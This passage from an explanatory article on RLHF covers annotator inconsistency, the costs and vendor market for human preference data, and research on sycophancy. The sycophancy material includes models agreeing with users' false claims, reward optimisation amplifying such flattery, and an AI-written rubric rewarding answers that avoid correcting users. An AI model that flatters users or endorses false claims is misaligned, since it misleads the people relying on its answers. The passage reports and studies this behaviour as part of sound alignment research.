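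These are extreme cases, but annotators who rated two similar items gave them scores at least 15 points apart 20% of the time in one dataset and 36% in the other. The researchers also examined 44 cases in which someone rated exactly the same exchange inconsistently. In 57% of these inconsistent cases, they judged that the content gave no plausible basis for a stable preference. They accept that people probably do have real preferences when one answer is clearly better.

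Large datasets may not average out this inconsistency, because the less consistent annotators also rated content as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Checking for it costs money, but repeating a small subset of items would reveal much of it. No one yet knows whether removing unstable ratings produces a better reward model. A thumbs-up is even harder to interpret, because the same user almost never rates the same answer twice.

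### How much sycophancy comes from human feedback?

Preference training may get more blame than it deserves. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the other five, it left the score unchanged or lowered it.

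This is good evidence that developers also need to clean up their example answers. It doesn't rule out user ratings as a cause of GPT-4o's flattery, because these models learned from fixed comparisons by DPO or a related method, not by reinforcement learning on such ratings. Some of the example answers may also come from models that had learned to flatter through RLHF.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how earlier training and the reward could work together. They prove that optimization makes agreement with false claims more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones. The size of the change also depends on how often the model already agrees after earlier training. For example, if agreeing always earns a reward 0.5 higher than correcting, and $\beta = 0.5$, a model that agrees with false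 claims 20% of the time will agree about 40% of the time after optimization.

A reward model that scores corrections higher on average can still increase sycophancy. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are very charming, score 3. With light optimization ($\beta = 2$), agreement falls from 20% to 17%. With strong optimization ($\beta = 0.5$), it rises to 58%, because the high scores of the few charming answers outweigh everything else. A developer who tested only a lightly optimized version would see sycophancy fall.

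Much also depends on whom the developer asks. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how agreeable the answers in three human datasets were, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one:

| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
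|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Crowdworkers judging as if they were the user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Raters preferred agreement mostly where the user was right, as they should. The worrying figure is the 23.4% for Chatbot Arena. Its voters judge replies to their own messages, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs-up. The datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so we can't tell from the table how much the choice of raters matters.

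### What developers can do about it

The most direct remedy is to choose and instruct raters better, and the Community Alignment figures suggest that this can work. The researchers also recommend checking how the data treats valid and invalid claims and rebalancing it before training. But experience and bonuses did not keep Wen and colleagues' evaluators from being misled, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent. Better instructions can stop raters from rewarding flattery they recognize, but they don't help a rater who believes the wrong answer.

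For that case, researchers including Sharma and colleagues suggest giving raters AI help, such as a model that criticizes the answer, writes test cases or argues the other side. In 2024 Wen and colleagues pointed out that researchers had rarely tested such help on errors that mislead people, the kind that matter here.

Shapira and colleagues would instead correct the reward, with a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the example where agreeing earns 0.5 too much, subtracting 0.5 keeps sycophancy at 20%. The penalty doesn't remove that 20%, and someone still has to identify the prompts in which the user is wrong.

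OpenAI responded by testing for sycophancy separately, and such tests have become more demanding. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built one with 3,298 messages, each labeled for whether the user's claim deserves agreement, so a model doesn't lose points for agreeing with someone who is right. Across 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Adding a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini, though Claude 4.6 Opus hardly changed. OpenAI had also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, so a test that leaves out information about the user can make a model look safer than it will be in use.

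### Whether AI labels inherit the fault

AI judges can also reward flattery without being asked to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each rubric, and on an opposite rubric that played down the same value.

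After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first kind of rubric and 36.9% with the opposite kind. The rate was higher with the first kind for all 20 values, and the gap grew throughout training. The researchers had picked values likely to cause the problem, and for 20 random values the effect went in both directions. The 3-point gap is therefore evidence that the fault can arise, but it doesn't measure how common the fault is in commercial training.

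An AI judge is easier to correct once someone has noticed the problem. Sharma and colleagues made the Claude 2 reward model less sycophantic by placing a request for truthful answers, and a reply agreeing to it, before each conversation. When they used it to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to flatter, it chose sycophantic answers less often than before, though still far more often than a judge that could always identify the truth. A developer can also read the line about contentious corrections in a rubric and delete it. ChatGPT's click data contained the same preference but no such line, and OpenAI found the preference only after users had access to the model.

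## What human feedback costs

Developers pay raters for their judgments and pay to run AI judges, though ChatGPT's users click thumbs-up for free. Few developers publish what they pay, and most available prices are outside estimates. These prices vary with the task and with what counts as one label.

### The price of one label

Lee and colleagues at Google estimated that, at 2023 prices, a human label cost $0.67 and an AI label cost $0.06. The human figure uses the rates of Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words. For each label, a rater had to read a Reddit post and two summaries, which together averaged 304 words.

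The AI cost estimate uses GPT-4's prices, although PaLM 2 made the labels in the experiment. The judge model reads a prompt of 830 tokens at $0.03 per thousand tokens and writes 61 tokens of reasoning at $0.06 per thousand. It does this twice, once for each order of the summaries, for a total of 5.7 cents.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate leaves out the cost of training raters, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the AI judge. It also uses the rate for sorting texts into categories, which is probably easier than comparing two answers. Summaries are also short, and comparing two 500-word answers at the same rate per word would cost about $2.20.

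In *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert estimates that a human preference costs $1 to more than $10 and an AI preference less than $0.01. That makes human labels at least 100 times as expensive as AI labels, compared with about 11 times in Google's earlier estimate. He explains that the cost of human labor has stayed about the same, while the price of a given level of model performance keeps falling. His higher price for human labels may therefore reflect longer answers and harder prompts more than higher wages.

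Prices also depend on the kind of work. *Futures of the data foundry business model*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects from around the time of Llama 3.1, describes a Scale AI price list on which basic example answers were fairly cheap and a scientific report was extremely expensive. Lambert wasn't sure whether each price covered a whole conversation or a single response.

### Where the Llama 2 estimate comes from

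The same uncertainty about units affected Lambert's estimate for Llama 2. When Meta released the model in July 2023, his first post on it put the cost of the comparisons at $20–25 million, assuming that Meta paid roughly market rates. Within days, Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* lowered this to about $8 million, because he had overlooked that each prompt led to a conversation of about four turns.

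The correction is approximate. According to a note added to the first post, the original figure was too high by a factor of two, but a factor of four would have brought $20 million down to $5 million. So $8 million is one informed observer's guess about the market, and Meta could have paid a very different amount. Lambert put the whole Llama 2 project at $20–45 million, so the comparisons would account for between a sixth and two fifths of the total.

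At $8 million, 1.4 million comparisons cost about $5.60 each. That is within Lambert's 2026 range but doesn't confirm it, because both numbers come from him. At Google's $0.67 each, the same comparisons would have cost $950,000. In a later post, reproduced on the site Personal Learnings, Lambert guesses that Meta spent $10–20 million or more on preference data for a final model, not counting experiments.

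The table collects these estimates, along with Lambert's figure for a small contract:

| Item | Date of estimate | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label, two short summaries | 2023 | $0.67 | Lee and colleagues |
| AI label, two short summaries | 2023 | $0.06 | Lee and colleagues |
| All of Llama 2's comparisons | 2023 | About $8 million | Interconnects |
| Human preference | 2026 | $1 to over $10 | Lambert |
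| AI preference | 2026 | Under $0.01 | Lambert |
| Small contract for human preferences | 2026 | About $500,000 | Lambert |

### A worked budget

Google DeepMind's online method needed about a tenth as many comparisons as training on a fixed dataset. The next table applies that reduction to a project that would otherwise need 200,000 labels. The last row follows Microsoft's RLTHF, which used human labels for 6% of its dialogue data.

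| Plan | Cost at Google's 2023 prices | Cost at Lambert's 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 human labels, fixed dataset | $134,000 | $200,000 to over $2 million |
| 20,000 human labels, online | $13,400 | $20,000 to over $200,000 |
| 200,000 AI labels, fixed dataset | $12,000 | Under $2,000 |
| 20,000 AI labels, online | $1,200 | Under $200 |
| 200,000 AI labels plus 12,000 human ones | $20,040 | About $13,000 to over $120,000 |

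Online learning makes both human and AI labels cheaper. At 2023 prices, human labels collected online cost $13,400, only 12% more than a fixed set of AI labels. If collecting AI labels online brings the same gain, they cost $1,200, and human labels remain about 11 times as expensive. The evidence for the gain is also stronger for AI labels, because DeepMind's rater was itself a model.

At Lambert's prices, 20,000 human labels from online learning still cost at least ten times as much as 200,000 AI labels collected without it.

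Online human labels may also cost more per label than ordinary ones, because raters have to be paid while they wait for the model's new answers. The method still saves money on labels as long as each one costs less than ten times the usual price. The budget omits the computing cost of the online method's extra answers, and it assumes that human and AI labels are equally useful, which Google found only on some tasks.

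### Delay, management and waste

The price of a label is only part of what a developer pays for human data. In his book chapter on preference data, Lambert describes a typical small contract as six weekly deliveries for about $500,000. The developer usually throws out a larger share of the early batches, while it and the vendor are still working out what they want from the raters.

Suppose such a contract delivers 10,000 comparisons a week, at $8.33 each. If the developer discards the first batch and half of the second, the remaining 45,000 comparisons effectively cost $11.11 each. The developer hopes to see the model improve by week four or five, which leaves little time to change course.

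When Lambert's team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, first bought human preference data, its training process wasn't ready to use it. The data brought no meaningful improvement in the team's tests. Deliveries continued, so in the last weeks raters were comparing answers from models the team had little confidence in.

A team can't easily postpone a contract while it fixes such problems, because vendors schedule their raters weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and programming. Comparisons also become outdated as the model changes during the delay. An AI judge can relabel the whole dataset as soon as someone finds a mistake in the instructions. In the worked budget, that costs another $12,000 at 2023 prices, while a second set of human labels costs another $134,000 and takes several more weeks.

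Managing a vendor also takes work. The developer and vendor have to agree on long, detailed instructions that cover unusual cases, and the developer needs people who can check each delivery and adjust the next one. Lambert guessed in 2023 that RLHF on the scale of Llama 2 would need at least six to ten people. Vendors favor customers with large budgets or famous names, so a new team may wait longer for its data. Some vendors have failed to deliver what they promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Lambert thinks developers probably "waste" millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model, and treats this as a normal cost of doing business.

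The Interconnects post on data vendors notes that it has become hard to guarantee that none of the work sold as human feedback came from a language model. If a rater asks a chatbot which summary is better, the developer pays $0.67 for a label it could have gotten from a model for $0.06. The developer also loses the independent judgment it hired a person for, which is the more serious loss if the chatbot misreads the same requests that the model in training does.

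Outside vendors also create a security risk. Mercor, which supplies experts to train and test AI models, suffered a cyberattack in March 2026. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. A developer could avoid some of this risk by employing raters directly, as Google has done, but it would have to recruit and manage them itself.

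### Does human data cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data now costs more than computing. They compared the total estimated 2024 revenue of data-labeling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total reported cost of computing for leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost.

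Zhu and Kang's comparison counts labeling much more broadly than computing. Labeling revenue covers everything that customers bought that year, including data for experiments, unreleased models and failed projects. The computing costs cover only the final training runs of the chosen models and exclude earlier research and data center construction, as Zhu and Kang note in footnotes. If experiments and failed runs cost a little over twice as much as the final runs, total computing costs would equal the labeling revenue.

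The revenue also covers much besides RLHF, including example answers, problems with checkable solutions and tests of finished models. Scale AI also had a separate subsidiary for labeling images. Even if 3.1 is the correct ratio of these two totals, it doesn't show what share of a model's budget goes to human comparisons.

Zhu and Kang add two examples:

| Model | Training examples | Assumed cost of human data at $100 each | Reported compute cost | Ratio |
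|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model | About 140,000 | $14 million | $500,000 | 28 |
| SkyRL-SQL, which writes database queries | 600 | $60,000 | $360 | 167 |

These amounts are estimates, and nobody reported paying them. Zhu and Kang assumed a price of $100 per example for a human label, not one copied from another model's output. They point out that human data would still cost more than compute at $10 per example. But at $1, MiniMax-M1's data would cost $140,000, less than a third of the cost of compute. Paying an expert to write a hard problem and check its solution may well cost $100, but paying someone to choose between two short answers costs less.

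The compute costs are low partly because both projects started from pretrained models. Fine-tuning can be a small part of the total compute cost, as it was for InstructGPT, and adding the cost of pretraining would lower both ratios. But a team that fine-tunes an existing model doesn't pay for pretraining again, so Zhu and Kang's version is the relevant one, and the team's data could easily cost more than its computing.

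Zhu and Kang also report that labeling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. The 88-fold figure can hardly describe the whole market. They attribute it largely to Mercor, which grew from $1 million to $100 million in annualized revenue, but Scale AI alone took in about $870 million in 2024, so Mercor was too small to drive such an increase in the total. The figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which would give a small, fast-growing company as much weight as a large one.

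Lambert took nearly the opposite view in a 2024 post on data vendors, writing that developers could still regard human data as cheap next to their spending on GPUs, the chips used for training. The two positions may be compatible, because a developer's whole GPU bill is much larger than the cost of one final training run. Zhu and Kang's evidence supports the narrower conclusion that human data has become a major expense worth tracking alongside compute.

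### The market in 2026

The most detailed recent financial figures are for Mercor. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarizes, in Chinese, a July report in The Information that took them from a financial document. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. By June, Mercor's monthly revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and the company expected to reach $2.8 billion by the end of 2026.

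Investors expect this demand to last. In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. Snorkel AI, another training data provider, raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

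Zhu and Kang cite a Bloomberg report that Scale AI expected revenue of $2 billion in 2025, up from $870 million in 2024. Surge AI's revenue would be a better guide to spending on raters' comparisons, because Surge specializes in RLHF and in preferences from experts.

These revenue figures combine comparisons with rubrics, difficult tasks and test environments. If Lambert's figure of $8 million is right, Mercor's $614 million is about 77 times what Llama 2's comparisons cost. Developers may be buying far more comparisons than Meta did in 2023, but much of the money probably goes to other work or to more expensive judgments.

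Mercor appears to be moving in that direction. It bought Deeptune, whose team spent two years building copies of hundreds of business applications in which AI agents can practice. Foody describes the company's work mainly as testing agents and building such practice environments. As with rubrics, an expert sets the standard once, so no person has to judge each attempt. Some researchers expect these environments to replace part of human feedback.

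Developers also buy data that was not created for training. *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* (Dina, 2026) describes a company that sells AI developers real business records for training agents. These records show how people do their jobs but contain no ratings of a model's answers, so OOAK's revenue is not spending on the human feedback used in RLHF.

Companies still pay for people to compare models' answers, however. In 2024, Thomas Scialom, who led work on fine-tuning at Meta, said that he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences and RLHF instead of written example answers. Arena, the company behind the Chatbot Arena site, now sells companies preference tests of their models. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course that this business reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within eight months. These tests evaluate models and don't necessarily train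 them.

### Raters' pay and working conditions

Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, who include lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates. In the first half of 2026, it paid them about $410 million. Foody says Mercor's network has more than five million experts. An equal split would have given each of them about $82 for the six months, so most must do little or no paid work for the company, and the average doesn't show what an active expert earns per hour.

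Contractors' pay is also the main limit on Mercor's profits. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and rose to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecasts 46% for next year and 56% for 2030. It could reach those margins by charging more, paying contractors a smaller share, or selling more reusable products such as tests and environments. Reuse would make the human work cheaper per use without lowering anyone's pay.

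Conditions for less specialized raters have been worse. Lambert wrote in his 2024 post that much of Scale AI's workforce was abroad and had poor working conditions, which had damaged the company's reputation. Demand for specialists was pushing Scale to hire more people in the United States and other Western countries, where they cost more. In contrast to the poor conditions abroad, he also quotes an account of Scale flying about 50 contractors to Austin for several days of work on Google's Bard chatbot, with karaoke in the evenings.

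A low price per label can also limit how carefully a rater reads. If a vendor charges $0.67 for a comparison and, like Mercor, passes on two thirds, the rater gets about 45 cents. That is $13.40 an hour at two minutes per comparison, but only $5.36 at five minutes. Raters paid by the label lose income when they stop to think about what an unclear request means, so a developer who wants them to do this has to pay for the time.
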